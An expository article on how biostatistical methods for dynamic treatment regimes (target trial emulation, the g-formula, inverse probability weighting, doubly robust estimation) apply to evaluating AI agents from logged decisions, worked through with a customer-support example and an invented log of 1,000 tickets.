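# Learning from logged decisions: what the statistics of dynamic treatment regimes teaches about training and evaluating AI agents

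## Treatment regimes, logged decisions and AI agents: the shared vocabulary

A dynamic treatment regime is a set of rules, one for each decision point, that maps the information available so far to the next action. The term comes from biostatistics, where the information is a patient's record and the action is a treatment. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to choose actions over time for the best eventual result, call the same thing a policy. Researchers in both fields sometimes can't try a policy out and have only a record of decisions made under a different one. Statisticians have worked on that problem since the 1980s. It now also faces anyone who uses logs of past work to train or evaluate an AI agent (a system, usually built on a language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal).

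### A regime in the clinic and a regime at the help desk

Suppose a patient starts a drug for depression, and the doctor measures the symptoms again after eight weeks. If they have halved, the patient stays on the drug. If they have eased a little, the doctor adds a second drug, and if they have not changed, the doctor switches to a different one. The regime is the whole rule, including the branches this patient never enters, so two patients under the same regime can receive different treatments. As *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics* (2022) points out, this looks like ordinary care to the patient, while the clinician is following decision rules set in advance. Cancer immunotherapy involves similar decisions. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* lists continuing, interrupting, switching and adding local therapy among the actions such a rule chooses between.

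A real regime can be a one-line rule. Fast Track, a randomised trial of a programme to prevent conduct disorders in children, included home visits to families. Each semester a counsellor scored the family's functioning on a six-item questionnaire, with low scores meaning greater need. *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Murphy, 2003) gives the rule for the following semester: 16 visits for a score of 8 or less, 8 visits for a score from 9 to 16, and 4 visits for a higher score. A family that scores 7, 12 and 18 in successive semesters gets 16, then 8, then 4 visits. The team did not want to give every family 16 visits, because it feared that too many visits would make families dependent, label them, and drive some out of the programme.

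At each turn of a conversation, a customer-support agent can answer, ask a clarifying question, or escalate to a human. One possible policy asks when the customer has not named the product, answers when the help pages cover the problem, and escalates after two failed answers. With a language model, nobody needs to write such a rule down. The model's weights and settings fix a probability for each action given the transcript, and that is also a policy, but a random one. The outcome might be whether the customer's problem is solved within a week. As in the clinic, early actions affect later ones. A clarifying question at turn two uses up some of the customer's patience but may prevent an escalation at turn five.

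### Two sets of names for the same objects

The logging policy is the policy, human or machine, that produced the recorded decisions. The target policy is the one whose results we want to know without running it. Its value is the average outcome if it handled every case, and off-policy evaluation estimates that value from a log that another policy produced. The propensity is the probability that the logging policy takes a given action after a given history.

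There are $K$ decisions in all. The history $H_k$ contains everything recorded before decision $k$, including past actions, and $A_k$ is the action taken at that decision. The final outcome is $Y$. The logging policy is $\mu$ and the target policy is $\pi$.

| Biostatistics | Reinforcement learning | For the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic treatment regime | Target policy | The rule for answering, asking or escalating |
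| Propensity | Logging probability, $\mu(a \mid h)$ | The chance of an escalation, given this transcript |
| History | State | The transcript and account data so far |
| Potential outcome under a regime | Return under a policy | Whether this ticket would have ended solved |
| Positivity | Coverage, support | The log contains the actions the new rule would take |

The rows for state and return need care. In reinforcement learning, a state must contain whatever is needed to predict what comes next given the action. The full history can always serve as the state, but a compressed state, such as a summary of the transcript, must also keep whatever influenced the logged actions. The return is a sum of rewards over time, often with later rewards discounted, and it equals $Y$ when the only reward arrives at the end. Rawat (2026) warns more generally in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*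 that the labels describe the roles of the two policies but do not supply the assumptions that connect one policy's log to the other's results.

### Potential outcomes and the three conditions

Those assumptions are about outcomes nobody saw. For any sequence of actions $\bar a = (a_1, \dots, a_K)$, the potential outcome $Y(\bar a)$ is the outcome the same case would have had under that sequence. A ten-turn conversation with three possible actions at every turn has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ potential outcomes, and the log shows one. A policy picks its actions as the case unfolds, and $Y^{\pi}$ is the outcome the case would have had under policy $\pi$. The value of the policy is the average of these outcomes across cases, $V(\pi) = E[Y^{\pi}]$. We can learn this value from a log under three conditions.

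Consistency says that an action in the log is the same action, with the same effect, as the one the new policy would carry out. The recorded outcome is then the potential outcome for the sequence that really took place:

$$\text{if } \bar A = \bar a, \text{ then } Y = Y(\bar a),$$

and the same holds for everything observed along the way. Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, list a companion assumption, that the treatment of one case does not change the outcome of another. The notation already presupposes it, since $Y(\bar a)$ has room for one case's actions only.

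Sequential exchangeability says that, given the recorded history, each logged action was unrelated to how the case would have gone under other actions. Writing $W$ for the whole collection of a case's potential observations and outcomes,

$$A_k \perp W \mid H_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

A hidden confounder, something that influenced both the logged decision and the outcome but is not in the log, breaks this condition. Murphy allows an unmeasured factor to influence the choice of treatment, as long as it does so only through the measured past. For example, a customer's temper can lead a support worker to escalate without breaking the condition if the worker learned of it only from the transcript. In reinforcement learning, the condition is often easy to miss because it is part of the description of the data. RL Theory's *17. Introduction*, a chapter on learning from a fixed batch, assumes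 that each logged action depends on past data.

Positivity says that every action the target policy would take was sometimes taken in the log after the same kind of history. For every history $h_k$ that can arise under $\pi$,

$$\pi(a \mid h_k) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu(a \mid h_k) > 0.$$

Wang and Tom require a stronger condition, that every admissible action has a positive probability after every possible history, because they want to search among all regimes for the best one. Evaluating a single given policy requires only the weaker condition.

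With all three in hand, the value of a policy that was never run becomes a quantity computed from the log. For two decisions and a target policy without randomness,

$$V(\pi) = E\Big[\,E\big[\,E[\,Y \mid H_2, A_2 = \pi(H_2)\,] \,\big|\, H_1, A_1 = \pi(H_1)\,\big]\Big].$$

This is the G-computation formula of the biostatistician James Robins, and it is evaluated from the inside out. The first step averages the outcomes of logged cases with a given history at the second decision where the action taken was the one $\pi$ would choose. The second step averages those results over the histories that follow $\pi$'s first action, and the third averages over the mix of cases at the start. Positivity guarantees that the log contains cases that match $\pi$'s choices. Exchangeability lets them stand in for everyone with the same history, and consistency means their recorded outcomes are the ones $\pi$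 would have produced.

The importance weight of a logged sequence is the product of the target policy's probabilities for the actions taken, divided by the same product for the logging policy. If the target policy would certainly ask and then answer, and the logging policy took those two actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the weight is $1/(0.5 \times 0.2) = 10$, so that one conversation counts as ten. The Q-function gives the expected final outcome of taking a given action now and following a given policy afterwards. A doubly robust estimator combines importance weights with a model of the outcome. It is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true value as the log grows, if either the weights or the outcome model is correct.

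Imitation, or behaviour cloning, trains a model to reproduce the logged actions without using the outcomes. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed log, with no new interaction, to look for the policy with the best outcome.

### How two fields arrived at one problem

The statistical work began with studies of deaths among factory workers exposed to a poison over many years. Workers who leave the job receive no further exposure, and disabled workers tend to leave. Robins (1986), in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, showed that the usual comparison of death rates by cumulative exposure can then understate the harm, whether or not the analyst adjusts for employment status. The unadjusted comparison can do so because the most exposed workers are the ones who were healthy enough to stay, while adjusting removes any harm that exposure did by making people too ill to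 work. A customer's irritation at turn four plays the same double role as employment status, since an earlier bad answer can cause it and it prompts the escalation that follows.

Robins's solution was to treat the study as a double-blind randomised trial in which each subject's assigned protocol had been erased from the data file, and to compare mortality across the protocols. He applied the method to copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic and found an adverse effect on deaths from all causes and from lung cancer that standard methods had failed to detect.

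That work dealt with the effects of a given course of exposure. Murphy went further in 2003 with a method that uses experimental or observational records to estimate which regime has the highest average outcome. Robins published his own methods for finding optimal regimes in 2004. Moodie (2007) showed that Murphy's model is a special case of Robins's, although the two methods of estimation are not equivalent.

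Reinforcement learning researchers had meanwhile arrived at similar mathematics by studying control problems. *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), the Cambridge thesis of Christopher Watkins, presented reinforcement learning as incremental dynamic programming, a gradual version of the classical method of solving a many-step decision problem backwards from its last step. The thesis introduced Q-learning, which estimates the Q-function of the best policy from experience. *Q-Learning* (1992), by Watkins and Dayan, then proved that the estimates converge to the correct values if they are stored in a table and the learner repeatedly tries every action in every state. This sampling condition looks a lot like positivity. An agent that is free to explore can meet it by trying more actions, but an analyst with only hospital records is limited to the treatments that were given.

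Statistics and reinforcement learning already overlapped by 2014, when Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues described Q-learning alongside A-learning, a related statistical method, and applied both to data from a depression study. Rawat shows that the statisticians' procedure, which regresses the outcome on the last decision and then works backwards, is the same computation that reinforcement learning researchers call batch fitted Q-iteration. The statisticians added the prior question of whether the log determines the answer at all. *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics* attributes the small number of real uses of these methods in health care to weak ties between methodologists and applied researchers.

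### Why a simulator makes the problem disappear

Researchers in much of reinforcement learning never had to ask that prior question. Rawat describes their traditional position as "simulator omnipotence": the researcher owns the process that generates the data, can vary the actions at will, and can produce millions of runs of the policy under study at almost no cost. A developer building a coding agent whose tasks come with automatic tests is close to this position. They can estimate a new policy's value by running it on a thousand tasks and averaging the scores. The new policy makes all the choices in those runs, so they don't have to adjust for another policy's choices.

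Murphy marks the difference between a simulator and a log with a small change in notation. The expected outcome is *indexed* by the action when the researcher can set the action in a simulator and see what follows. In a log, the expected outcome is *conditional* on the action, which means it is an average over the cases in which somebody chose that action. The two formulas look nearly identical, but they are equal only under an assumption such as sequential exchangeability.

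The builder of the support agent has last year's tickets but cannot rerun those conversations with the same customers. A simulated customer helps only to the extent that it reacts like a real one, and more simulation cannot show whether it does. Rawat describes an earlier pricing project at the online retailer Tmall, where the team also had no accurate simulator of its market. The team trained a policy on the logged decisions of pricing specialists, checked it on held-out transactions, and then went directly to live field experiments lasting 15 to 30 days.

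### Three kinds of log

How believable the three conditions are depends a good deal on who made the logged decisions.

In the first kind of log, people made the decisions, as in hospital records or tickets handled by support staff. Nobody recorded a propensity, so the analyst has to estimate it, and exchangeability becomes a claim about what the staff knew and whether it was recorded. Murphy points out that Fast Track staff may have used detailed summer interviews when they assigned visits, and that a future programme may not have such interviews. The analyst then needs the interviews in the history to account for the logged choices, but the target policy has to work without them. The same mismatch arises when a support worker can see a billing screen that the agent cannot access.

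A log of the second kind comes from a model that drew its actions at random and recorded the probabilities. This is close to a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART), in which researchers can randomise each participant again at later decision points. Murphy notes that exchangeability holds in such trials and in computer experiments where the distribution of each decision depends only on past information. According to *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials*, it can also hold when the probabilities change as results come in, because they are still known from the history. Positivity then requires limits on how much the probabilities can change.

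Rawat, however, writes that known logging probabilities do not establish exchangeability. Both statements are right, and the difference is in what was logged. If the model also saw a retrieved document or a customer note that nobody stored, the recorded probability is conditional on more than the recorded history, and the missing item can be a hidden confounder. A builder who wants the benefits of a randomised trial therefore has to save everything the model saw, as well as the probabilities.

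The third kind mixes the two, with a model proposing and people editing or overriding. Fast Track again gives a precedent from biostatistics. A written rule set the number of visits, and staff sometimes departed from it on their own judgment. Murphy, van der Laan and Robins (2001), in *Marginal mean models for dynamic regimes*, call selection by the rule planned and selection by staff judgment unplanned. For an agent, suppose the model drafts an answer with probability 0.7 and a reviewer stops one such draft in five. If reviewers never turn any other kind of draft into an answer, an answer goes out with probability $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$. The 0.7 is recorded, but the 0.8 is an average over a reviewer's reasons, which may well include things that the transcript does not show, so the reviewer's part of the decision has to be treated like any other human decision. Separating the two parts requires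 a log that keeps both the draft and the final message and records who chose the final message.

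## Stating the question as a trial one would run

Whether those three conditions are believable depends on the question being asked, which a log does not specify. Target trial emulation is a way to specify it. Before using the records, the analyst writes the protocol for the randomised trial they would run if they could, and then uses the records to imitate that trial.

Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, state a question about hormone therapy and breast cancer as a trial protocol. The trial would admit women within five years of menopause who have never had cancer and have not used hormones for two years. Women in one group stay off hormones. Women in the other start hormones and continue unless they have a blood clot or heart attack or develop cancer, which makes this strategy a simple dynamic regime. Follow-up starts at assignment and ends when a woman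 is diagnosed with breast cancer, dies, loses contact or reaches five years. The protocol also specifies the outcome, the contrast between the strategies and the analysis.

Stating the question as a trial rules out some analyses. A trial can't recruit people on the basis of what they will do next year, so its emulation can't either. If a database records mammograms but not their findings, analysts can't use it to emulate a trial that excludes women with breast calcifications. They then have to decide whether a different trial would still be worth emulating, and Hernán and Robins expect several rounds of such revision.

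Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have mostly not stated their questions as trials. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire found no study of sepsis treatment or of taking patients off ventilators that was framed as a target trial.

### Where the clock starts

In a real trial, eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up coincide at a moment epidemiologists call time zero. An analyst working from a log chooses the timing of all three afterwards and can easily choose inconsistently.

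Suppose 1,000 customers write to a help desk and 200 of them give up before their fifth message. At the fifth message, staff escalate 400 of the remaining 800 at random. Escalation makes no difference, and a quarter of each half give up later. An analyst follows every customer from the first message and compares those who were ever escalated with those who never were. Of the 400 escalated customers, 100 gave up (25%). Of the other 600, 300 gave up (50%). Escalation seems to halve the rate, but only because the 200 early leavers are all in the second group. Escalated customers had, by definition, stayed until the fifth message, and epidemiologists call this guaranteed period immortal time. If the analyst starts follow-up at the fifth message instead, both rates are 25%.

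The error can be large in real data. *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data* (Fu, 2023) gives an example about when patients with kidney failure should start dialysis. Two common designs with misplaced clocks made starting early look dangerous, with hazard ratios (roughly, ratios of death rates) of 1.46 and 1.58. With the clock aligned, the ratio was 0.96, close to the result of a randomised trial. These mistakes are also common. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies using the target* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 75% of a sample of 200 drug studies had at least one avoidable error of this sort. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) gives 70% for what looks like the same sample.

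Follow-up can also start too late. Hormone therapy raises the risk of heart disease soon after a woman starts it, so women who have taken it for years are those who got through that early period without developing the disease. An early study compared these women with non-users, and the therapy seemed to protect the heart. A later analysis of the same data compared women who were just starting the therapy with women who were not, and found a higher risk among the starters. Evaluating a customer support policy only from the fifth message onwards repeats the mistake, because the data leave out customers who quit because of the first four replies.

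### Cases that go missing

Filtering on anything that happened after time zero can bias a comparison even when follow-up starts at the right time. Hansford, Islam and colleagues describe a comparison of single and double knee replacement that included only patients who supplied data a year after surgery. If the type of operation affects who supplies data, and something like persistent pain affects both who supplies data and the outcome, the comparison is biased.

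Satisfaction surveys can make two equally effective actions in a support log look different. Suppose escalating and answering directly each solve 600 problems out of 1,000. Half of all escalated customers return the survey. Among customers who got a direct answer, half of those whose problem was solved return it, but only a fifth of the others do, most of whom have gone elsewhere. Among the returned surveys, the share of problems solved is 60% for escalation and 300 out of 380, or 79%, for direct answers.

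Dropping conversations that ended early is a version of this error that looks like data cleaning. Suppose answering at once solves 700 of 1,000 tickets, 500 within two turns and 200 in four or more, while asking a question first solves 650, all in four or more turns. Answering at once is better, by 70% to 65%. But if the training pipeline discards conversations shorter than four turns, it removes the 500 quick successes, and the measured success rate of answering at once falls to 200 out of 500, or 40%.

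The quick successes belong in the average because their outcomes are known. When a customer's outcome is unknown because their account moved to another system, the analyst should instead keep the case up to the move and then censor it, meaning that it stops contributing. Similar cases that remain in view get more weight to compensate. If 80% of comparable cases remain, each counts as $1/0.8 = 1.25$ cases. Hernán and Robins note that judging which cases are comparable may require information from after time zero, since a customer's experience along the way can affect whether their case is lost.

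### Rules that start out alike

Policies for sequences of decisions create a further difficulty, because two of them can prescribe the same actions for a long time. At the first message, a conversation fits both "escalate after two failed answers" and "escalate after three". *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) discusses a medical equivalent, which is whether to start the anaemia drug epoetin when haemoglobin falls below 11 grams per decilitre or wait until it falls below 10. Every patient begins above 11, so all of them initially fit both strategies. Sorting patients by what they later received would reintroduce immortal time.

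One solution is to enter a copy of each case under every rule it is compatible with, and to censor a copy when the case departs from its rule. If staff escalate after the second failed answer, the copy under the "two" rule continues and the copy under the "three" rule is censored. If the first answer solves the customer's problem, neither copy is censored. The remaining copies are not representative, since staff may escalate angry customers sooner. Each copy is therefore weighted by one over the probability of having stayed with its rule. When the target policy has no randomness, this weight is the same as the importance weight.

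Hansford, Islam and colleagues show how much this can matter with a study of chemotherapy for colon cancer. When the analysts sorted patients by the length of treatment they completed, shorter treatment appeared to more than triple the death rate (hazard ratio 3.33). That comparison is biased because patients who die early can't complete a long course. Copying, censoring and weighting lowered the ratio to 0.96, with a wide interval of 0.43 to 2.14.

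Sometimes a decision not to act has no recorded date. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* criticizes the whole approach on these grounds, because routine care often has no single moment when the people who started a treatment and those who did not were equally under consideration for it. Its example is statins for older adults, which doctors often put off while they deal with other illnesses and medicines. Support logs have less of this problem because each customer message calls for a reply, so it marks a moment when answering, asking and escalating were all possible.

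### When time steps reverse cause and effect

Doctors and nurses act when something happens, but most reinforcement learning methods expect decisions at regular intervals. Analysts therefore divide hospital records into time bins. In the usual format for sepsis, as Spear and colleagues describe it, a patient's record runs from 24 hours before onset to 48 hours after, in up to 18 four-hour bins.

A patient's glucose is 120 at 7:00 and 240 at 9:00, so a nurse raises the insulin at 9:10, and by 11:30 the reading is 150. If the analyst uses the average for the 8:00 to 12:00 block, 195, as the state in which the nurse acted, that state already includes the effect of the insulin. The standard remedy is to take the state from the previous block. In the resulting record, the nurse raises the insulin at a glucose of 120 and glucose then rises to 195, so the 240 reading that prompted the insulin appears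 to be a result of it.

*Off by a beat* (Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines this misalignment in sepsis records. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) measures how often it happens with insulin in intensive-care records, taking the state from the preceding block, as the remedy recommends. When an insulin change followed a glucose reading in the same block, binning reversed their apparent order more than 70% of the time. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

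The team tested how this affects a learned policy, using a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients and irregular gaps between decisions. They trained three algorithms on the original log and on resampled versions of it, then ran the resulting policies in the simulator. Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the one that had produced the log, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timings. Off-policy evaluation on the binned data did not reveal the problem and predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The size of the effect may differ on real wards, because the simulated gaps were random, whereas real clinicians check more often on patients who are getting worse. Still, 43 of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had resampled their data.

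Shorter blocks may help. Sun's *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* found the best overall performance and stability with steps of one or two hours, although the pattern varied with how the policies were learned. Frost and colleagues prefer to keep the original timings and use a method that models the gaps.

A support log records messages in order, but an analyst can still misjudge what was known when a decision was made. If a specialist corrects the "problem type" field after a worker escalates a ticket, and the database keeps only the latest value, the worker would appear to have escalated the ticket based on a diagnosis that nobody had made yet.

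### One label, several actions

Even when everything is in the right order, the logged action may not be the one the new policy would carry out. This is a failure of consistency, and it often happens because one label covers several different actions. Fu gives the example of lowering body mass index (BMI). People can do this through diet, exercise, surgery or a drug such as semaglutide, and these may affect survival differently, so "the effect of a lower BMI" is a blend of several effects. The sepsis studies have a milder form of the problem. They sort doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs into five levels each, which makes 25 possible actions, and they can merge several decisions made within a four-hour block into one action.

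If the label $a$ covers several versions $v$ of an action, the log gives

$$E[Y \mid h, a] = \sum_v P(v \mid h, a)\, E[Y \mid h, a, v],$$

which depends on the mix of versions at the time. Suppose three-quarters of escalations went to a specialist team that solved 90% of them, and the rest to a general queue that solved 50%. The log shows a success rate of $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 80\%$ for "escalate". If the new agent can reach only the general queue, the figure to expect is nearer 50%, and a larger log won't reveal the gap.

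The analyst should not adjust for the specialists' skill if the new policy will use the same specialists, because their skill is part of what it means to escalate. Fu makes the same point with kidney transplants from living and deceased donors. The analyst should adjust for differences between the recipients but not between the donors, because the quality of the donor's kidney is part of the treatment.

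An action's effect can also depend on who carries it out. Hernán and Robins observe that patients and their doctors usually know which treatment the patient is getting, so records can emulate only an unblinded trial. That is not a drawback if future patients will also know. But if the logged replies came from named staff and the new ones will come from an AI agent, a customer who would restart a router because a person asked might ignore the same sentence from the agent.

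Strictly, a log of human decisions can emulate only a trial in which *staff* follow the new rule. It doesn't show whether an agent following that rule would do as well. Redefining the action as "an answer from a machine" restores consistency, but positivity then fails because nobody in the log received such an answer. A small randomised comparison in which staff and the agent send the same replies would measure the difference directly.

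### A protocol for the support log

The protocol below is for a company that wants to know whether a simple rule would handle failed payments better than its staff do now. It pairs each part of the trial with its counterpart in the log. *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline to Advance Rural and Remote* reports that the 2025 TARGET reporting guideline requires this pairing.

| Part of the protocol | The trial | The log |
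|---|---|---|
| Eligible cases | Customers who report a failed payment and have had no payment ticket for 30 days. Suspected fraud is excluded, because staff must always escalate it. | Text of the first message and earlier tickets, but not the category chosen when the ticket closed |
| Start of the clock | Arrival of the first message, before any reply | Its timestamp |
| Decision points | Each customer message until escalation or day seven | The same, with the transcript and account data as they stood at that moment |
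| Options at each | Answer from the help pages, ask a clarifying question, or escalate to the payments team | Staff replies, sorted into the same three options |
| New rule | Ask once if the product is unknown. Answer if the help pages cover the problem. Escalate if they do not, if the product is still unknown, or after two failed answers. | Tickets that follow the rule, up to the point where they depart from it |
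| Comparison | Staff use their own judgment | All eligible tickets |
| Assignment | At random, when the clock starts | Adjustment at every decision for the recorded reasons behind it |
| Outcome | The payment goes through within seven days | The payment system's own record |
| Losses | Accounts that move to a provider whose records the company cannot see | Censored on the day of the move, with more weight on similar cases |
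| Contrast | Difference in success rates if staff follow each policy throughout | The same |

The fraud exclusion limits the trial to cases in which staff could really have made either choice. *Opportunities, challenges and future perspectives for target trial emulation in critical care* applies the same principle to patients on ventilators. The outcome comes from the payment system rather than from staff records because staff might check more carefully on the tickets they escalated, and so record more successes for them.

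If a customer names the product, receives one answer and never writes again, the payment record on day seven still shows whether the problem was solved, so the case counts under both policies. If staff instead escalate after a single failed answer, the ticket stops counting toward the new rule at that point but still counts toward current practice. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) treats current practice as a regime that assigns whatever the decision-makers would have chosen anyway. Apart from the correction for losses, its value is the average outcome in the log. The new rule's value must be estimated from the tickets that staff happened to handle as the rule requires.

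## Estimating what a policy would have achieved

Once a protocol fixes the policy, the starting point and the outcome, the analyst has to estimate the policy's value from the log. The obvious calculations can give wrong estimates even when consistency, sequential exchangeability and positivity all hold. A log small enough to check by hand shows why, and what the correct methods do differently.

### A log of 1,000 tickets

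This invented log has 1,000 support tickets with two decisions each. Staff first decide whether to ask a clarifying question, and they ask it on a random half of the tickets. A ticket then takes a bad turn if the customer writes back that the reply did not help. This happens on 20% of tickets with the question and 60% of tickets without it. Staff then decide whether to escalate, which they do after 80% of bad turns and on 25% of other tickets. After a bad turn, staff solve 50% of the tickets they escalate and 30% of those they don't. They solve 80% of the other tickets whether or not they escalate.

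| Question asked | Bad turn | Escalated | Tickets | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 80 | 40 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 20 | 6 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 100 | 80 |
| Yes | No | No | 300 | 240 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 240 | 120 |
| No | Yes | No | 60 | 18 |
| No | No | Yes | 50 | 40 |
| No | No | No | 150 | 120 |

Staff solved 664 tickets in all, so the value of current practice is 0.664. The target policy is to ask first, then escalate if and only if the turn was bad.

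### How ordinary comparisons mislead

In this log, escalating a ticket never lowers the chance of success, and after a bad turn it raises that chance by 20 points. Yet staff solved 280 of the 470 tickets they escalated (0.60) and 384 of the 530 they did not (0.72). This comparison makes escalation look harmful because 320 of the 470 escalated tickets had already taken a bad turn, compared with 80 of the other 530.

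The usual remedy is to control for the bad turn in a regression. This corrects the estimated effect of escalation but makes the estimate for the clarifying question wrong. Among tickets with the same kind of turn and the same second action, the success rate is the same whether or not staff asked the question. For example, after a bad turn and an escalation, 40 of 80 tickets succeeded with the question and 120 of 240 without it. The estimated effect of the question is therefore zero, because the question helps by preventing bad turns and holding the turn fixed removes that whole benefit. The bad turn has the same double role as employment status in Robins's study of factory workers.

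Leaving the bad turn out of the regression makes escalation look harmful again. Among tickets with the question, staff solved 67% of those they escalated and 77% of the rest. No single regression of this kind correctly estimates the effects of both actions.

Adjusting for the bad turn can even create an effect where none exists. Suppose half of all tickets are hard, nobody records which ones, and staff solve 40% of hard tickets and 80% of easy ones whatever they do. A hard ticket always takes a bad turn, and an easy one does so only if staff skip the question. Among tickets that take a bad turn, those where staff asked the question are all hard, so staff solve 40% of them. Those where they skipped it are half hard and half easy, so staff solve 60%. The question appears to do harm, though it makes no difference to the outcome. This can happen without hidden confounding, because a ticket's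 difficulty need not influence either decision except through the recorded turn.

### The g-formula, one decision at a time

The G-computation formula, or g-formula, avoids these mistakes by handling each decision separately. Let $A_1 = 1$ if staff ask the question, $B = 1$ if the ticket takes a bad turn, and $A_2 = 1$ if staff escalate. The target policy $\pi$ sets $A_1 = 1$ and $A_2 = B$.

Staff asked the question at random, so the tickets with the question are representative of all tickets:

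$$V(\pi) = E[Y^{\pi}] = E[Y^{\pi} \mid A_1 = 1].$$

Next, split those tickets by the turn they took:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{b} P(B = b \mid A_1 = 1)\, E[Y^{\pi} \mid A_1 = 1, B = b].$$

By sequential exchangeability and consistency, the tickets on which staff then did what $\pi$ would do can stand in for all tickets with the same history, so

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{b} P(B = b \mid A_1 = 1)\, E[Y \mid A_1 = 1, B = b, A_2 = b],$$

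and every term on the right can be read from the log. The result is $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.74$. Positivity holds because 80 tickets lie behind the 0.5 and 300 behind the 0.8.

If staff skip the question but still escalate after every bad turn and no others, the value is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.62$, so the question adds 12 points. The regression did not show this gain because it effectively used the log's overall rate of bad turns, 40%, for both groups. That gives a value of $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.68$ with or without the question.

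Real histories are too varied to list in a table. *Optimal Treatment Regimes* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that uses simulation. The analyst draws a starting history from the log, applies the policy's first rule, draws what happens next from a fitted model, applies the next rule, and so on until the outcome. The average outcome over many runs estimates the policy's value. The method needs a model of everything in the history that matters later, so Li and colleagues recommend it when there is enough data to fit flexible models or strong clinical theory to justify simple ones. For the support agent, this would mean modelling how customers reply.

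Fitted Q-evaluation gets the same answer from regressions alone. On this log it takes three steps:

1. Regress the outcome on the history and action at the second decision.
2. Give every ticket the predicted success rate for the action $\pi$ would take there, which is 0.5 after a bad turn and 0.8 otherwise.
3. Regress those predictions on what was known at the first decision and the action taken there.

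The last regression gives 0.74 with the question and 0.62 without it. The first regression includes the bad turn, which explains the choice to escalate, but the last omits it because including it would hide the benefit of asking. The procedure resembles Q-learning but uses the target policy's action at each step instead of the best one.

The weakness of this approach is that every regression has to be right. Wang and Tom show that this can be hard when the policy is the best regime. Even if the outcome at the last decision is linear in the history, the correct model one decision earlier is usually far from linear, because the policy switches actions at a threshold. In tasks with no fixed end, the analyst repeats the same regression until the answer settles, and it may not settle. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026) explain in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* that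 the regression fits best in the states with the most logged data, which may not be the states the target policy visits most. The usual guarantees require that the chosen type of model can represent the true Q-function. They also require Bellman completeness, which means that one step of the procedure, applied to any function of that type, gives another function of that type.

### Weighting the tickets that followed the policy

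Inverse probability weighting needs no model of the outcome. It uses only the tickets on which staff did what the policy prescribes, and weights each one by the inverse of the probability that they would do so.

Of the 1,000 tickets, 380 fit the target policy. Of these, 80 had the question, a bad turn and then escalation. Each has weight $1/(0.5 \times 0.8) = 2.5$, so together they represent 200 tickets, 100 of them solved. The other 300 had the question, no bad turn and no escalation. Each has weight $1/(0.5 \times 0.75) = 2.67$, so together they represent 800 tickets, 640 of them solved. The total is 740 solved out of 1,000, or 0.74 again.

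To see why this works in general, write $\rho_k = \pi(A_k \mid H_k)/\mu(A_k \mid H_k)$ for the weight at decision $k$. Then

$$E[\rho_1 \rho_2 Y] = E[\rho_1 \rho_2 Y^{\pi}] = E[\rho_1 Y^{\pi}] = E[Y^{\pi}].$$

The first step uses consistency, since $Y$ equals $Y^{\pi}$ on every ticket where staff followed the policy, and all other tickets have a weight of zero. The second step uses exchangeability, which implies that among tickets with the same history and the same $Y^{\pi}$, the chance that staff took the policy's action is still the propensity. The weight $\rho_2$ therefore averages to 1 among these tickets. After a bad turn, for instance, 80% of them have $\rho_2 = 1/0.8$ and the rest have zero. The third step repeats the argument for the first decision.

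For this policy the weights hardly matter, because staff followed it about as often after a bad turn (80%) as otherwise (75%). They matter more for the policy "ask first and never escalate". Staff solved 246 of the 320 tickets that fit it, or 77%, but only 20 of those tickets had a bad turn. With weights of 10 for those 20 and 2.67 for the others, the estimate is 70%, the correct value.

The weights in this log add up to 1,000, the number of tickets, but in a real log the two rarely match. If the coin had assigned the question to 550 tickets, with every other rate unchanged, the weights would add up to 1,100 and the estimate would be 0.81. The self-normalised form divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of tickets, which brings the estimate back to 0.74. Jiang and Li (2015) explain in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the self-normalised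 estimate is slightly biased, but the bias vanishes as the log grows, and the estimate varies less from sample to sample. It is also a weighted average of real outcomes, so an estimated success rate can't exceed 100%.

If rewards arrive along the way, each reward needs only the weights of the decisions made before it. This reduces the variance, but Jiang and Li note that the variance can still grow exponentially with the number of decisions, which leaves a small effective sample size.

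### The doubly robust estimator

The g-formula fails if the outcome model is wrong, and weighting fails if the propensities are wrong. A doubly robust estimator needs only one of the two to be right. It starts from the outcome model's prediction and uses weights to correct it. Survey statisticians developed an early version in the 1970s, with response probabilities in place of propensities. Bang and Robins (2005), in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, described such estimators for both missing data and causal questions. Jiang and Li extended a doubly robust method for single decisions to sequences of decisions by writing the estimator as a recursion. They cite the 2001 paper by Murphy, van der Laan and Robins for an earlier doubly robust estimator for dynamic treatment regimes.

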